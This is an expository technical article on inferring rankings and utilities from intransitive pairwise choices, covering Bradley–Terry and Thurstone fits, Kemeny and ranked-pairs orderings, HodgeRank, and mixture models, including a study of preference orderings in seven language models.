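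A careful researcher could easily run into this by collecting only as many trials per pair as are needed to tell each preference from a coin flip, here 12, 20 and 780. Fitting all the counts together then gives the ordering B, C, A, which reverses the 90% preference. The 780 trials keep the fitted probability for A and C close to the data, and the other two pairs have too few trials to move it much.

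Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023) make the same point with rock–paper–scissors in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*. If one player always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, no player is better overall. But if rock meets scissors more often than the other pairs meet, the model ranks rock first. Dividing each pair's counts by its number of trials before fitting avoids the problem, but it gives a percentage based on few trials the same weight as one based on many.

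### When the scores are finite

Zermelo and Ford proved that a best fit with finite scores exists if and only if a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. In the version given by Bong and Rinaldo (2022) in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, for any two options i and j, i must have beaten something that has beaten something else, and so on down to j. Each link in the chain needs only one win.

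If an agent always picks A over B, B over C and A over C, no chain of wins leads from C to A, because C never wins. Widening the gaps between the scores always makes the observed choices more probable, so the fitted scores grow without limit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that one option winning every comparison is enough to cause this.

An agent that always picks A over B, B over C and C over A passes the test, because the cycle contains the chains it requires. Each option wins half its comparisons, so the three scores are equal and the model predicts 50% on every pair. Spearing and colleagues remark that these predictions "couldn't be more wrong". The ornament shopper would get the same fit if she chose the same way every time, and so would the coffee drinker who cuts down on sugar one lump at a time. On average, so would an agent that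 flips a coin for every choice.

This method gives a finite utility function to a perfectly incoherent agent but not to a perfectly coherent one. This is because a score difference in the model is the logarithm of the odds of one choice against its reverse, and a finite estimate requires some reversed choices. If the coherent agent lapses on 10% of trials with each pair, the fitted gap between neighboring options is 1.6. The gap rises to 3.9 if it lapses on only 1%, though the strength of its preferences may be the same in both cases.

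The ranking can be recovered even when the choices don't yield finite scores. Butler and Whelan's procedure first looks for chains of wins. If a chain leads from i to j but none leads back, it sets the fitted probability of i over j to 1 and drops the comparisons between them. It then fits finite scores to the remaining comparisons. For the coherent agent, no comparisons remain to be fitted, but the procedure still returns the ranking A, B, C.

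### What a penalty does to small differences

Most software avoids infinite scores through regularization, which adds a penalty for large scores. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) uses a simple form that adds ε wins to each option in every pair the agent compared. Ridge penalties, which grow with the square of each score, and Bayesian priors that favor scores near zero have similar effects.

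If a pair has n real trials, the extra wins multiply its margin by n/(n + 2ε). If the running example has 20 trials per pair, the fitted probabilities change as follows.

| Extra wins each way | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The differences shrink roughly in proportion, so small ones do not vanish. With equal numbers of trials, the order also stays the same. But the size of a gap can depend largely on the settings. In one of Yan's examples, with seven comparisons among four options, the best option is 2,000 times as strong as the worst when ε is 0.001 and twice as strong when ε is 2. For the coherent agent, one extra win each way gives a gap between neighbors of 2.4 after 20 trials per pair and 4.6 after 200, although the agent's behavior does not change.

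Penalties can also change the ranking. An earlier method added extra wins to every pair, even those never compared, and in Yan's four-option example the second and third places depended on ε. Yan's version adds wins only to pairs that were compared. He states that it keeps the original ranking whenever the original scores are finite, which is true with equal numbers of trials but can fail otherwise. Suppose an agent picks A over B in 3 of 4 trials and C over B in 731 of 1,000, and never compares A with C. A's odds of being picked over B are 3.0 and C's are 2.72, so A ranks first. Adding one win to each option in both compared pairs lowers A's odds to 2.0 and C's only to 2.71, so C then ranks first.

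A lasso penalty shrinks small differences more strongly. It is proportional to the absolute gap between scores and can reduce a gap to zero. Spearing and colleagues cite work by Masarotto and Varin that uses such a penalty to group options of similar strength. In its simplest form, with the same weight for every pair and 100 trials per pair, B and C in the running example merge once the weight reaches 7.5 units of log-likelihood per unit of gap. The model then predicts that the agent will pick A over either of them 60% of the time. Grouping makes sense if a small gap means that the data can't separate two options. Here the agent picked B over C in 80 of 100 trials, and the gap was small only because the fit had already shrunk it.

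### Thurstone's model

In Thurstone's model, an option does not have one fixed utility. Each time the agent considers option i, its utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the agent picks whichever option has the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so

P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

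Bradley–Terry can be described in the same way, with a different distribution for the draws. Hamilton and colleagues report an explanation by Thompson and Singh, in which an impression of an option is made up of many small stimuli. If the impression is the average of the stimuli, the draws are approximately normal, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest single stimulus, the draws usually follow a Gumbel distribution, which leads to Bradley–Terry.

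When all the standard deviations are equal, the choice probability depends only on the difference in means, and the two models are hard to tell apart. For the running example, Thurstone's model gives 0.65, 0.55 and 0.69, which nearly satisfy the win equation. Strong preferences of 0.90 and 0.80 would imply 0.98 for A over C, compared with 0.97 under Bradley–Terry. Perfectly consistent choices also cause infinite scores in Thurstone's model. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) warns that the choice of distribution can considerably affect how accurately a researcher can estimate the scores, although earlier work suggested that it hardly matters in practice.

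Giving each option its own standard deviation makes more of a difference. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) treats this kind of model in general terms, with a separate distribution for each option's utility. Consider again an agent that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 85%. It violates strong stochastic transitivity, so neither Bradley–Terry nor the equal-variance model can match it. These values can:

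| Option | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 |

A and B have similar average utilities, but both vary so little that the agent seldom confuses them. C has a much lower average utility, but it varies so much that the agent sometimes chooses it. The formula gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85.

No choice of standard deviations can produce a majority cycle, however. The denominator in the formula is always positive, so the sign of the fraction depends only on μᵢ − μⱼ. The agent therefore picks i over j more than half the time exactly when i has the higher mean, and an ordering by means cannot contain a cycle. Correlation between the draws changes the denominator but not the sign. A cycle like the first advisor's, which came from switching between three orderings on different days, requires utilities that are not jointly normal.

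When A has the highest mean and C the lowest, the model also requires A over C to be at least as probable as the weaker of A over B and B over C. Under this constraint, the best fit to the running example approaches 0.90 for A over B and about 0.63 for both B over C and A over C. Its total divergence is 0.13, compared with 0.43 for Bradley–Terry. The fit preserves the 90% preference but still weakens the 80% preference and reverses C over A.

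To achieve this fit, the model gives A and B nearly equal mean utilities with very small standard deviations, and gives C a very large standard deviation. A researcher who took these standard deviations literally would conclude that the agent's view of C changes from one trial to the next. But the agent's view of C might depend on whether the alternative is A or B, and not vary at all between trials with the same alternative.

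## Finding the ordering that overturns the least

A Bradley–Terry fit weakens strong preferences because it tries to predict how often the agent makes each choice. If a researcher wants only an ordering, there is a more direct approach, which is to look for the one that goes against the agent's choices as little as possible. Slater's rule counts the pairs that an ordering overturns, and Kemeny's rule adds up their margins. For the running example, Kemeny's rule gives A, B, C and overturns only the 55% choice of C over A. (Some economists also use the nearest ordering to measure a person's welfare.)

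### Removing preferences and ordering options

In niplav's graph, arrows run from preferred options to the ones they beat. *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem* (Akbari, Escobedo and Sefair, 2026) defines a feedback arc set as a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. The minimum feedback arc set has the fewest arrows or, if the arrows have weights, the smallest total weight. Slater's rule gives every arrow the same weight, and Kemeny's rule weights each arrow by its margin.

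*The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) gives a short proof that removing arrows and ordering options are the same problem. If we take any ordering and remove the arrows that point upwards, from a lower option to a higher one, all the remaining arrows point down, so following them never leads back to the start. The removed arrows are therefore a feedback arc set.

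We can also turn any feedback arc set into an ordering. Once we remove the set, at least one option has no arrow pointing at it, because otherwise we could follow arrows backwards forever, which in a finite graph means going round a cycle. We put that option first, delete it, and repeat with the rest. The resulting ordering overturns only preferences in the removed set. So the smallest total weight of preferences that an ordering can overturn equals the smallest total weight of a feedback arc set.

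Removing a minimum set of arrows reverses the preferences they represent. Putting any one arrow back would close a cycle, since otherwise it wouldn't have needed removing, so the remaining preferences must imply the opposite preference. For example, an agent that drops its preference for C over A but keeps A over B and B over C must prefer A to C, and can't be indifferent between them.

These rules also cannot leave two options tied. Even if the agent picks each of two options exactly half the time, the ordering puts one above the other. Akbari and colleagues, who rank university departments by where their graduates find jobs, point out that this can place one department above another without justification. They propose a version of the problem that can keep some ties.

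### Six orderings and their costs

In 1961, Slater proposed a rule for ranking things by paired comparisons. Karpinski and Schudy (2010), in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, explain it with a chess tournament in which everybody plays everybody. An upset is a game the lower-ranked player won, and the best ranking under Slater's rule is the one with the fewest upsets.

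Kemeny's 1959 rule comes from voting. Each voter submits a ranking, and the rule picks the ordering that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs, summed over all voters. The result depends only on how many votes go each way on each pair. The rule therefore also works when the votes contain cycles, as Elkind and Shah note in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*. For a single agent, repeated trials take the place of voters.

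With 100 trials per pair, the table lists all six orderings of the running example, cheapest first by Kemeny's rule.

| Ordering, best first | Choices overturned | Slater cost | Kemeny cost | Single trials contradicted, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 | 0.1 | 85 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 1 | 0.6 | 135 |
| A, C, B | C over A, B over C | 2 | 0.7 | 145 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 1 | 0.8 | 155 |
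| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 2 | 0.9 | 165 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 2 | 1.4 | 215 |

Slater's rule leaves a three-way tie, which Kemeny's rule breaks in favor of the ordering A, B, C. Kemeny's rule also ranks the ordering A, C, B above B, C, A, even though A, C, B overturns two choices and B, C, A overturns only one.

The last column follows from an identity that Madarasi proves. Any ordering must contradict at least the minority of choices on each pair, which here is 10, 20 and 45 trials, or 75 in total. Overturning a pair adds its margin to that total, so A, B, C contradicts another 10 trials. When every pair has the same number of trials, the Kemeny ordering is the one that agrees with the most individual trials.

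The ordering doesn't show how strong any preference is. An agent that picks A over B 54% of the time, B over C 53% and C over A 51% also gets the ordering A, B, C, and so does an agent that always picks A over B, B over C and A over C. Kemeny's rule avoids flattening the 90% and 80% preferences only because it doesn't estimate choice probabilities. Predicting how often a repaired agent would pick A over C therefore requires another method.

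Kemeny's rule leaves an agent's majority choices unchanged if they contain no cycle. A Bradley–Terry fit can fail even this seemingly minimal requirement. Suppose an agent picks A over B 51% of the time, A over C 51% and B over C 95%. Its majority choices form the ordering A, B, C, which Kemeny's rule returns. But in 100 trials per pair, B wins 144 times and A only 102, so the Bradley–Terry ordering is B, A, C.

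### The most likely ordering

Kemeny's rule also has a statistical justification. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in the 18th century that votes are imperfect judgments about which option is really better. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, concludes that Condorcet had found a statistically correct rule for identifying the most likely ranking, which is the same as Kemeny's rule.

The model behind this, as Elkind and Shah describe it, assumes that one true ordering exists. Each voter compares every pair and gets each comparison right with the same probability r, which is above one half. The comparisons are independent, except that a voter whose answers form a cycle starts again. With an agent that answers one pair at a time, we can drop the restart. If an ordering contradicts D of N choices, then the probability of those choices, given that the ordering is true, is

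r^(N − D) × (1 − r)^D.

Since r is greater than 1 − r, this probability is highest when D is lowest. The Kemeny ordering is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate, whatever the exact value of r.

Suppose the running example has 20 trials per pair, with 18 choices of A over B, 16 of B over C and 11 of C over A. The ordering A, B, C contradicts 17 of the 60 choices, and the ordering C, A, B contradicts 27. If r is 0.7, the data are (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800, times as probable under A, B, C as under C, A, B.

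That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, which fit the running example badly. The model predicts the same accuracy on every pair, and its best single value is 72%. Taken literally, it therefore lowers the 90% and 80% preferences to 72% too. It also ignores how far apart two options are. A and C are furthest apart in the ordering, so they should be the easiest pair, but the agent agrees with the ordering on them in only 45% of trials.

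The shared error rate can change which ordering is most likely when pairs have different numbers of trials. With the 12, 20 and 780 trials from the earlier example, overturning C over A contradicts 78 more choices, while overturning A over B contradicts only about ten more. The most likely ordering is B, C, A, as it was for the Bradley–Terry fit. Measuring margins as shares of each pair's trials instead of counts gives A, B, C again, but Young's argument no longer supports the result.

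A more flexible model gives each pair its own error rate, still below one half. Overturning a pair then lowers the log-likelihood by roughly half the square of its margin, multiplied by the number of trials. If each pair has the same number of trials, C over A counts less than a seventieth as much as A over B, instead of an eighth. A, B, C is still the best ordering, with a much larger relative lead.

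Young's argument also assumes that the true comparisons form an ordering. Elkind and Shah drop this assumption, because people may compare options on several qualities, and the true comparisons may then form a cycle. If every set of pairwise preferences is equally likely in advance, the most likely truth is the majority choice on each pair. In the running example, these majority choices form the cycle. The cycle contradicts 15 of the 60 choices, while A, B, C contradicts 17, so at an r of 0.7 the cycle makes the data about five times as probable as A, B, C does. A, B, C is the most likely truth under Young's model only because the model, like the repair procedure of Maas and his co-authors, excludes true cycles.

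The option most likely to be best may not come first in the most likely ordering. To find it, we add up the probabilities of all the orderings that start with each option and choose the option with the highest total. Young notes that ranking by total wins sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best option. Elkind and Shah report a result by Procaccia and colleagues that if voters are almost always right, the option most likely to be best comes first in some Kemeny ordering, and if they are barely better than chance, it is one with the most total wins. A doctor who only needs to know which treatment to try first might therefore not want the Kemeny ordering.

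### Ranked pairs and the p-orderings

Nicolaus Tideman's ranked-pairs rule, published in 1987, goes through the preferences from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would create a cycle with those already accepted. On the running example, it works like the earlier repair procedure that starts with the most stable choices, and it gives the ordering A, B, C.

*p-Orderings* (Aazami and Bray, 2025) works through a case with four options. The margins, in votes, are 11 for A over C, 9 for C over D, 7 for D over A, 5 for B over C, 3 for B over D and 1 for A over B. The first two preferences give the order A, C, D. D over A would create a cycle, so the rule skips it. B over C puts B either above A or between A and C, and both positions already satisfy B over D. A over B, with a margin of only one vote, then decides between those positions, and the final ordering is A,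 B, C, D.

Kemeny's rule and Slater's rule give the same ordering here, because D over A is the weakest preference whose removal breaks every cycle. Both rules can give a different ordering from ranked pairs. Kemeny's rule will overturn one strong preference to keep several weak ones if the weak margins add up to more, which ranked pairs never does.

Aazami and Bray show that all three rules belong to one family. For any positive number p, the p-ordering is the one with the lowest total when each margin it overturns is raised to the power p and the results are added. They also take the p-th root of the total, which doesn't change which ordering has the lowest total. When p is 1, this is Kemeny's rule. As p approaches zero, each overturned margin counts as about 1, so the total becomes Slater's count of pairs. If the margins are all different and none is zero, a large enough p gives the ranked-pairs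 ordering.

The number p sets how much more a large margin counts than a small one. Suppose one ordering overturns margins of 10 and 2, and another overturns margins of 5 and 8. When p is 1, their totals are 12 and 13, so the first is better. When p is 2, the totals are 104 and 89, so the second is better. In the four-option example, the largest margin outweighs all the others together once p reaches 3, because 11 cubed is 1,331 and the other five cubes add up to 1,225.

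Powers are a good way to weight the margins because only they and their multiples meet the conditions Aazami and Bray set. The function must be continuous, depend only on the size of a margin, and never give a larger margin less weight. Multiplying all the margins by the same number must also leave the ordering unchanged. These conditions don't determine which power to use, so somebody still has to decide how many weak preferences a strong one is worth. With three options the decision hardly matters, since every positive p gives up the weakest choice in the cycle.

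In any p-ordering, the agent picks each option over the one directly below it at least half the time. If it didn't, swapping the two would overturn fewer choices and leave the order of every other pair unchanged. This condition alone rules out A, C, B and the two other orderings in the table that overturn two choices.

Aazami and Bray also prove that deleting the first or last option leaves the rest in an optimal order, but deleting one from the middle can reverse the order of its neighbors. Without B, the only pair left in the running example is A and C. The agent picks C over A 55% of the time, so the ordering becomes C, A. Whether the "repaired" agent prefers A to C therefore depends on whether the researcher asked about B. Adding near-copies of an option can also change a Kemeny ordering, but under ranked pairs the original winner or one of its copies still comes first.

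### How hard it is to compute

Listing every ordering becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Ten options have 3.6 million orderings, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10^18. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ordering is NP-hard. This means that a method guaranteed to be fast on every input would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which none is known.

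Finding the ordering that overturns the fewest choices is NP-hard even when the choices come from only three consistent rankings, as they would if an agent went through all the pairs three times and was consistent within each pass. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is NP-hard for four rankings and asked about three. Madarasi and, independently, Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, have now proved the result for three. Peters credits the central step of his proof to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model. Madarasi also shows that checking whether a given ordering is optimal is hard.

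These results describe the worst cases, and real problems are often much easier. A standard exact method is integer programming. In the version that Phung and Hamel (2025) use in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, a variable c(x, y) equals 1 if x comes before y and 0 if it comes after. For any three options the program requires

c(x, y) + c(y, z) + c(z, x) ≥ 1,

which prevents the three-way cycle in which y comes before x, z before y, and x before z. Applying this to every triple, in both directions, is enough to prevent longer cycles too, because when every pair has an order, any longer cycle contains a three-way one. A solver then looks for the values that contradict the fewest choices.

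Phung and Hamel reduce the solver's work by settling as many pairs as they can in advance. If an ordering of the running example puts B above A, moving A to just above B lowers the total overturned by 0.8 and adds back at most 0.1, which happens when A has to pass C. If an ordering puts C above B, moving C to just below B lowers the total by 0.6 and again adds back at most 0.1. Both moves improve the ordering, so every optimal ordering must have A above B and B above C, which settles the example without a search.

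*Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) reports that, in tests with 40 options, this kind of argument settled the order of between 76% and 94% of pairs, depending on the number of rankings. Phung and Hamel say that such shortcuts, combined with exact methods, can solve problems with up to a thousand options. Karpinski and Schudy give an exact algorithm that is slow only when even the best ordering contradicts many choices.

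If an exact answer takes too long, a researcher can sort the options from least to most often rejected. Karpinski and Schudy cite a proof by Coppersmith and colleagues that, with equal trials per pair, this ordering contradicts at most five times as many choices as the best ordering. With equal trials, it also ranks the options by total wins, as the Bradley–Terry model does, so the guarantee covers the Bradley–Terry ordering too.

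The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the totals it compares include the minority choices that no ordering can avoid contradicting. For the agent with probabilities of 51%, 51% and 95%, sorting gives B, A, C, which contradicts 105 of 300 choices, compared with 103 for A, B, C. That is far less than five times as many, but B, A, C overturns a majority choice and A, B, C overturns none.

Slower approximation schemes can get as close to the optimum as the researcher likes, still in polynomial time. In *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) propose getting around the problem by fitting scores with least squares, which is easy to compute.

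### When several orderings tie

Now suppose the agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time. The orderings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B each overturn one choice with a margin of 0.6, so all three are equally optimal under Kemeny's rule. Changing p doesn't break the tie, because equal margins stay equal when raised to the same power. Ranked pairs needs a separate rule to decide which preference to consider first.

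Software may still print a single ordering, such as the first it found. A Bradley–Terry fit at least makes the problem visible by giving all three options the same score.

Exact ties are less common in real data, but chance alone can break a tie. If the three true probabilities are all 80% and the researcher runs 20 trials per pair, the counts will usually differ slightly. Kemeny's rule will then overturn whichever choice had the lowest count and return a single answer. If a second experiment also gives a single answer, there is a two-in-three chance that it will be a different one.

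The number of tied orderings can grow quickly. For example, 30 options might be divided into ten groups of three. The agent always prefers options in earlier groups, but its preferences within each group form a cycle and are equally strong. Each group has three optimal orderings, so all 30 options together have 3^10, or 59,049.

Ties can also come from evenly split pairs. Phung and Hamel give an example in which four voters rank eight options and eight orderings are optimal. Option 3 ties with options 2, 5 and 8, and option 1 ties with option 7. All eight orderings put options 2, 3, 5 and 8 above 1 and 7, followed by 4 and then 6. A researcher could safely report that much and leave the rest open. The three optimal orderings for the equal three-way cycle don't agree on the order of any pair, so there would be nothing to report.

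## Modelling the cycle instead of removing it

If an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options equal scores, just as it would for an agent that chooses by coin flip. HodgeRank distinguishes the two agents by measuring how much of their behavior the fitted scores leave unexplained. Mixture models instead treat a cycle as the result of an agent switching between several consistent orderings. A 2026 study of seven language models found that such mixtures often predict the models' choices better than a single Bradley–Terry utility does, but it offers only weak evidence that the models hold several orderings.

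### Scores plus a remainder

Jiang and colleagues proposed HodgeRank, a least-squares method, as an easier-to-compute alternative to Kemeny's rule. For each pair of options, it needs a number that is zero when the agent is undecided and changes sign when the preference reverses. Either the margin or the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), would work. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference in utility.

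In the running example, the log-odds are 2.20 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and 0.20 for C over A. If one set of utilities explained all three, the log-odds would add up to zero, because (u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C)) + (u(C) − u(A)) = 0, but they add up to 3.78. No utilities can account for that total, so least squares assigns a third of it to each pair as a cyclic remainder.

| Choice | Log-odds | Cyclic remainder | Left for the scores |
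|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| B over C | 1.39 | 1.26 | 0.12 |
| C over A | 0.20 | 1.26 | −1.06 |

The last column (rounded, like the others) is consistent. It puts A above B by 0.94, B above C by 0.12, and A above C by the sum of the two.

HodgeRank's scores alone understate the strong preferences, much as a Bradley–Terry fit does. They predict A over B 72% of the time, B over C 53% and A over C 74%, compared with 65%, 55% and 70% under Bradley–Terry. Each method subtracts the same amount from every choice in the cycle, in log-odds for HodgeRank and in percentage points for Bradley–Terry. With margins instead of log-odds, HodgeRank's predictions match the Bradley–Terry fit to the nearest percentage point. HodgeRank's advantage is that it keeps the remainder, and adding it back recovers the original choice probabilities exactly.

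Using log-odds instead of margins can change the ranking. Suppose an agent picks B over A 55% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 99%. Margins rank B first, but log-odds rank A first because the step from 90% to 99% is larger in log-odds than the step from 50% to 90%. Log-odds are also infinite for a choice that never varies, so only margins work for the ornament shopper if she chooses the same way every time. Her scores would then be equal and her remainder would be 1 on every pair, compared with 0 for a coin-flipper.

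### What a large remainder means

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. The squared log-odds in the running example add up to 6.79, of which the scores account for 2.02 and the remainder for 4.77, or 70%. When the cyclic part is this large, Jiang and colleagues see no reason to think the scores are more informative than the remainder. By this measure, the ordering A, B, C is much less reliable than its Kemeny cost of 0.1 suggests.

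A large remainder doesn't require a cycle, however. If the agent picked C over A 49% of the time instead of 55%, there would be no majority cycle, but the remainder would still be 62% of the total. Jiang and colleagues distinguish intransitivity, which concerns only the direction of each preference, from inconsistency, which also concerns its size. With three options, though, a majority cycle always puts more than a third of the total in the remainder, because the square of a sum of positive numbers is larger than the sum of their squares.

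The remainder's share can also exaggerate the problem. If an agent follows the cycle 51% of the time on each pair, the share is 100%, even though the remainder is only 0.04 on each pair and the agent is close to indifferent. Researchers should therefore report the remainder's size as well as its share.

When some pairs are missing from the data, HodgeRank can split the remainder further into local inconsistency, which appears within triples of options whose three pairs the agent has all compared, and global inconsistency, which appears only around longer loops. Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, each 80% of the time, but never compares A with C or B with D. No triple is complete, so none can be inconsistent, yet the log-odds around the loop add up to 5.55. Asking about A and C would divide the loop into two triples whose totals add up to 5.55 whatever the answer,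 so at least one triple would be inconsistent. Once the agent has compared every pair, the whole remainder is local.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that if the remainder is mostly local, the broad ranking is reliable and only the order of close neighbors is in doubt. Gourmets might have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and again among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but agree that the second group is better. This interpretation fails when every pair has been compared, because the global part is then always zero. In the running example, the remainder is entirely local, yet the choice that conflicts with the ranking is between the top option and the bottom one. With complete data, the researcher has to check which triples are inconsistent.

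### Adding a cyclic term to Bradley–Terry

A statistical model can include the cyclic remainder from the start. The log-odds of picking i over j become uᵢ − uⱼ + cᵢⱼ, where uᵢ and uⱼ are the options' utilities and cᵢⱼ is a cyclic term. With three options, the model has two independent utility differences and one independent cyclic term, so it can match any three choice probabilities. With ten options, it has nine independent differences and 36 independent cyclic terms for 45 pairs, so without some restriction it would only reproduce the data.

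Okahara and colleagues use a prior that pulls the cyclic terms towards zero unless the data support them. They also use measured attributes of each pair to explain part of the pattern. Their method gives the probability that each form of stochastic transitivity holds, and it can return a ranking in blocks, which separates options only where the evidence is strong enough. For an agent with many near-even preferences, such a ranking could be more useful than a complete ordering.

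Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, instead restrict the complexity of the whole table of log-odds, so that a few patterns explain most of it. They estimate the table directly, and their fitting problem is convex. The earlier result that models able to represent a cycle lack convexity doesn't apply here, because it covers models that calculate each probability from parameters attached to individual options.

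Their method predicts matches in the strategy game StarCraft II better than Bradley–Terry does. In their best model of the game, more than 70% of triples violate a demanding form of transitivity. A triple violates it if one player does at least as well against the stronger of two opponents as against the weaker, even if the three don't form a cycle. Majority cycles are usually much rarer. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* counts 476 among the 6,545 triples of characters in the fighting game Street Fighter, and 90 among 161,700 triples of jokes that people rated.

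### Switching between orderings

The first advisor, whose pooled choices formed a cycle, has three consistent orderings, one for each teaching day, and uses each a third of the time. If A is the alumni center, B the library and C the coffee shop, the orderings combine as follows.

| Ordering, best first | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
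| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Share of trials | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

HodgeRank would give the three options equal scores and put everything in the remainder. The data would therefore look wholly inconsistent under HodgeRank, even though the other account breaks them down into three consistent orderings.

With these three orderings, the majority choices form a cycle as long as an agent uses each of them less than half the time. If it uses one of them more than half the time, the majority choices match that ordering. Changing the weights can therefore remove the cycle without changing the orderings.

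No mixture can reproduce the running example, which fails the triangle inequality. The nearest mixture picks A over B 84% of the time, B over C 71% and C over A 44%. Like the Bradley–Terry fit, it reverses the preference for C over A, but its total divergence from the data is 0.06, compared with 0.43 for the Bradley–Terry fit.

Choice probabilities also don't identify the orderings behind them. An agent that ranks the options A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half picks each option in every pair 50% of the time, as does an agent that chooses by coin flip. To tell them apart, a researcher would need linked answers, such as all three pairwise choices from one conversation, and would have to assume the agent keeps the same ordering throughout.

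### Mixtures in seven language models

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applies this idea to seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair of 50 items. Two tasks were judgments about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, the latter based on the Moral Machine experiment on driverless-car dilemmas. The other two were factual questions about which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

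Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single utility with noise could explain the choices. They ranked the items by average win rate and measured how far each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from a null model in which the choice probability could be any non-decreasing function of the gap between two items' win rates. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all the pooled data. It was also larger when they analyzed each combination of wording and order separately, typically by 0.02 to 9.2 percentage points per triple, so some of the significant differences were tiny.

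They then fitted a mixture with up to five components. For each comparison, the mixture draws a component at random, then either picks either option with equal probability or uses that component's own Bradley–Terry scores. The effective number of components is the exponential of the entropy of their weights, so equal weights on two components give 2. The table shows the estimates, with an asterisk where the fit converged poorly.

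| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

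Nineteen of the 28 fits clearly have more than one component. These include all four fits that converged poorly, so excluding those four leaves 15 of 24. The highest estimates are close to the limit of five, and in tests on simulated data the method recovered five components less reliably than one, two or three.

The results for people on the Moral Machine task are easier to interpret, because the data come from many individuals who may well disagree. The largest component (59% weight) represents a preference for sparing children and pregnant women. Another (26%) represents a preference for sparing doctors, executives and others of high status. Gemma 4 31B's single component resembles the first.

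Chawla and colleagues checked whether the extra components were just fitting noise by leaving out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting each model's choices on them. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry utility. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities. Yet the method inferred more than one component for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities, so it often infers components that add little to its predictions.

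### Whether the models hold several orderings

Chawla and colleagues' test supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that no single ordering can explain the choices, because the null model assumes that every option's utility varies by the same amount and in the same way. A Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each option doesn't assume this. Such a model, with one ordering of average utilities, exactly fits the earlier agent with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues also gave each outcome its own variance, so the test doesn't rule out their model, though Chawla and colleagues list it among those that share the null's assumption.

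If the noise is not normally distributed, independent utilities can even produce a majority cycle. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* gives the example of Efron's four dice:

- Die A has four 4s and two 0s.
- Die B has six 3s.
- Die C has two 6s and four 2s.
- Die D has three 5s and three 1s.

Die A beats die B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each two thirds of the time. Each die's distribution stays the same whichever die it faces.

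The controls for wording and order are also incomplete, because when Chawla and colleagues hold the order fixed, a preference for the first option listed can cause violations by itself. Suppose an agent with fixed utilities would pick B over C 62% of the time, C over A 82% and B over A 88%, and that being listed first triples an option's odds. If the prompts always list the options alphabetically, these figures become 83%, 60% and 71%. The preference for B over A is now weaker than the preference for B over C, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. The main analysis removes this effect by pooling the two orders, but it also pools the four wordings. Fixing the wording and averaging over the two orders would deal with both problems.

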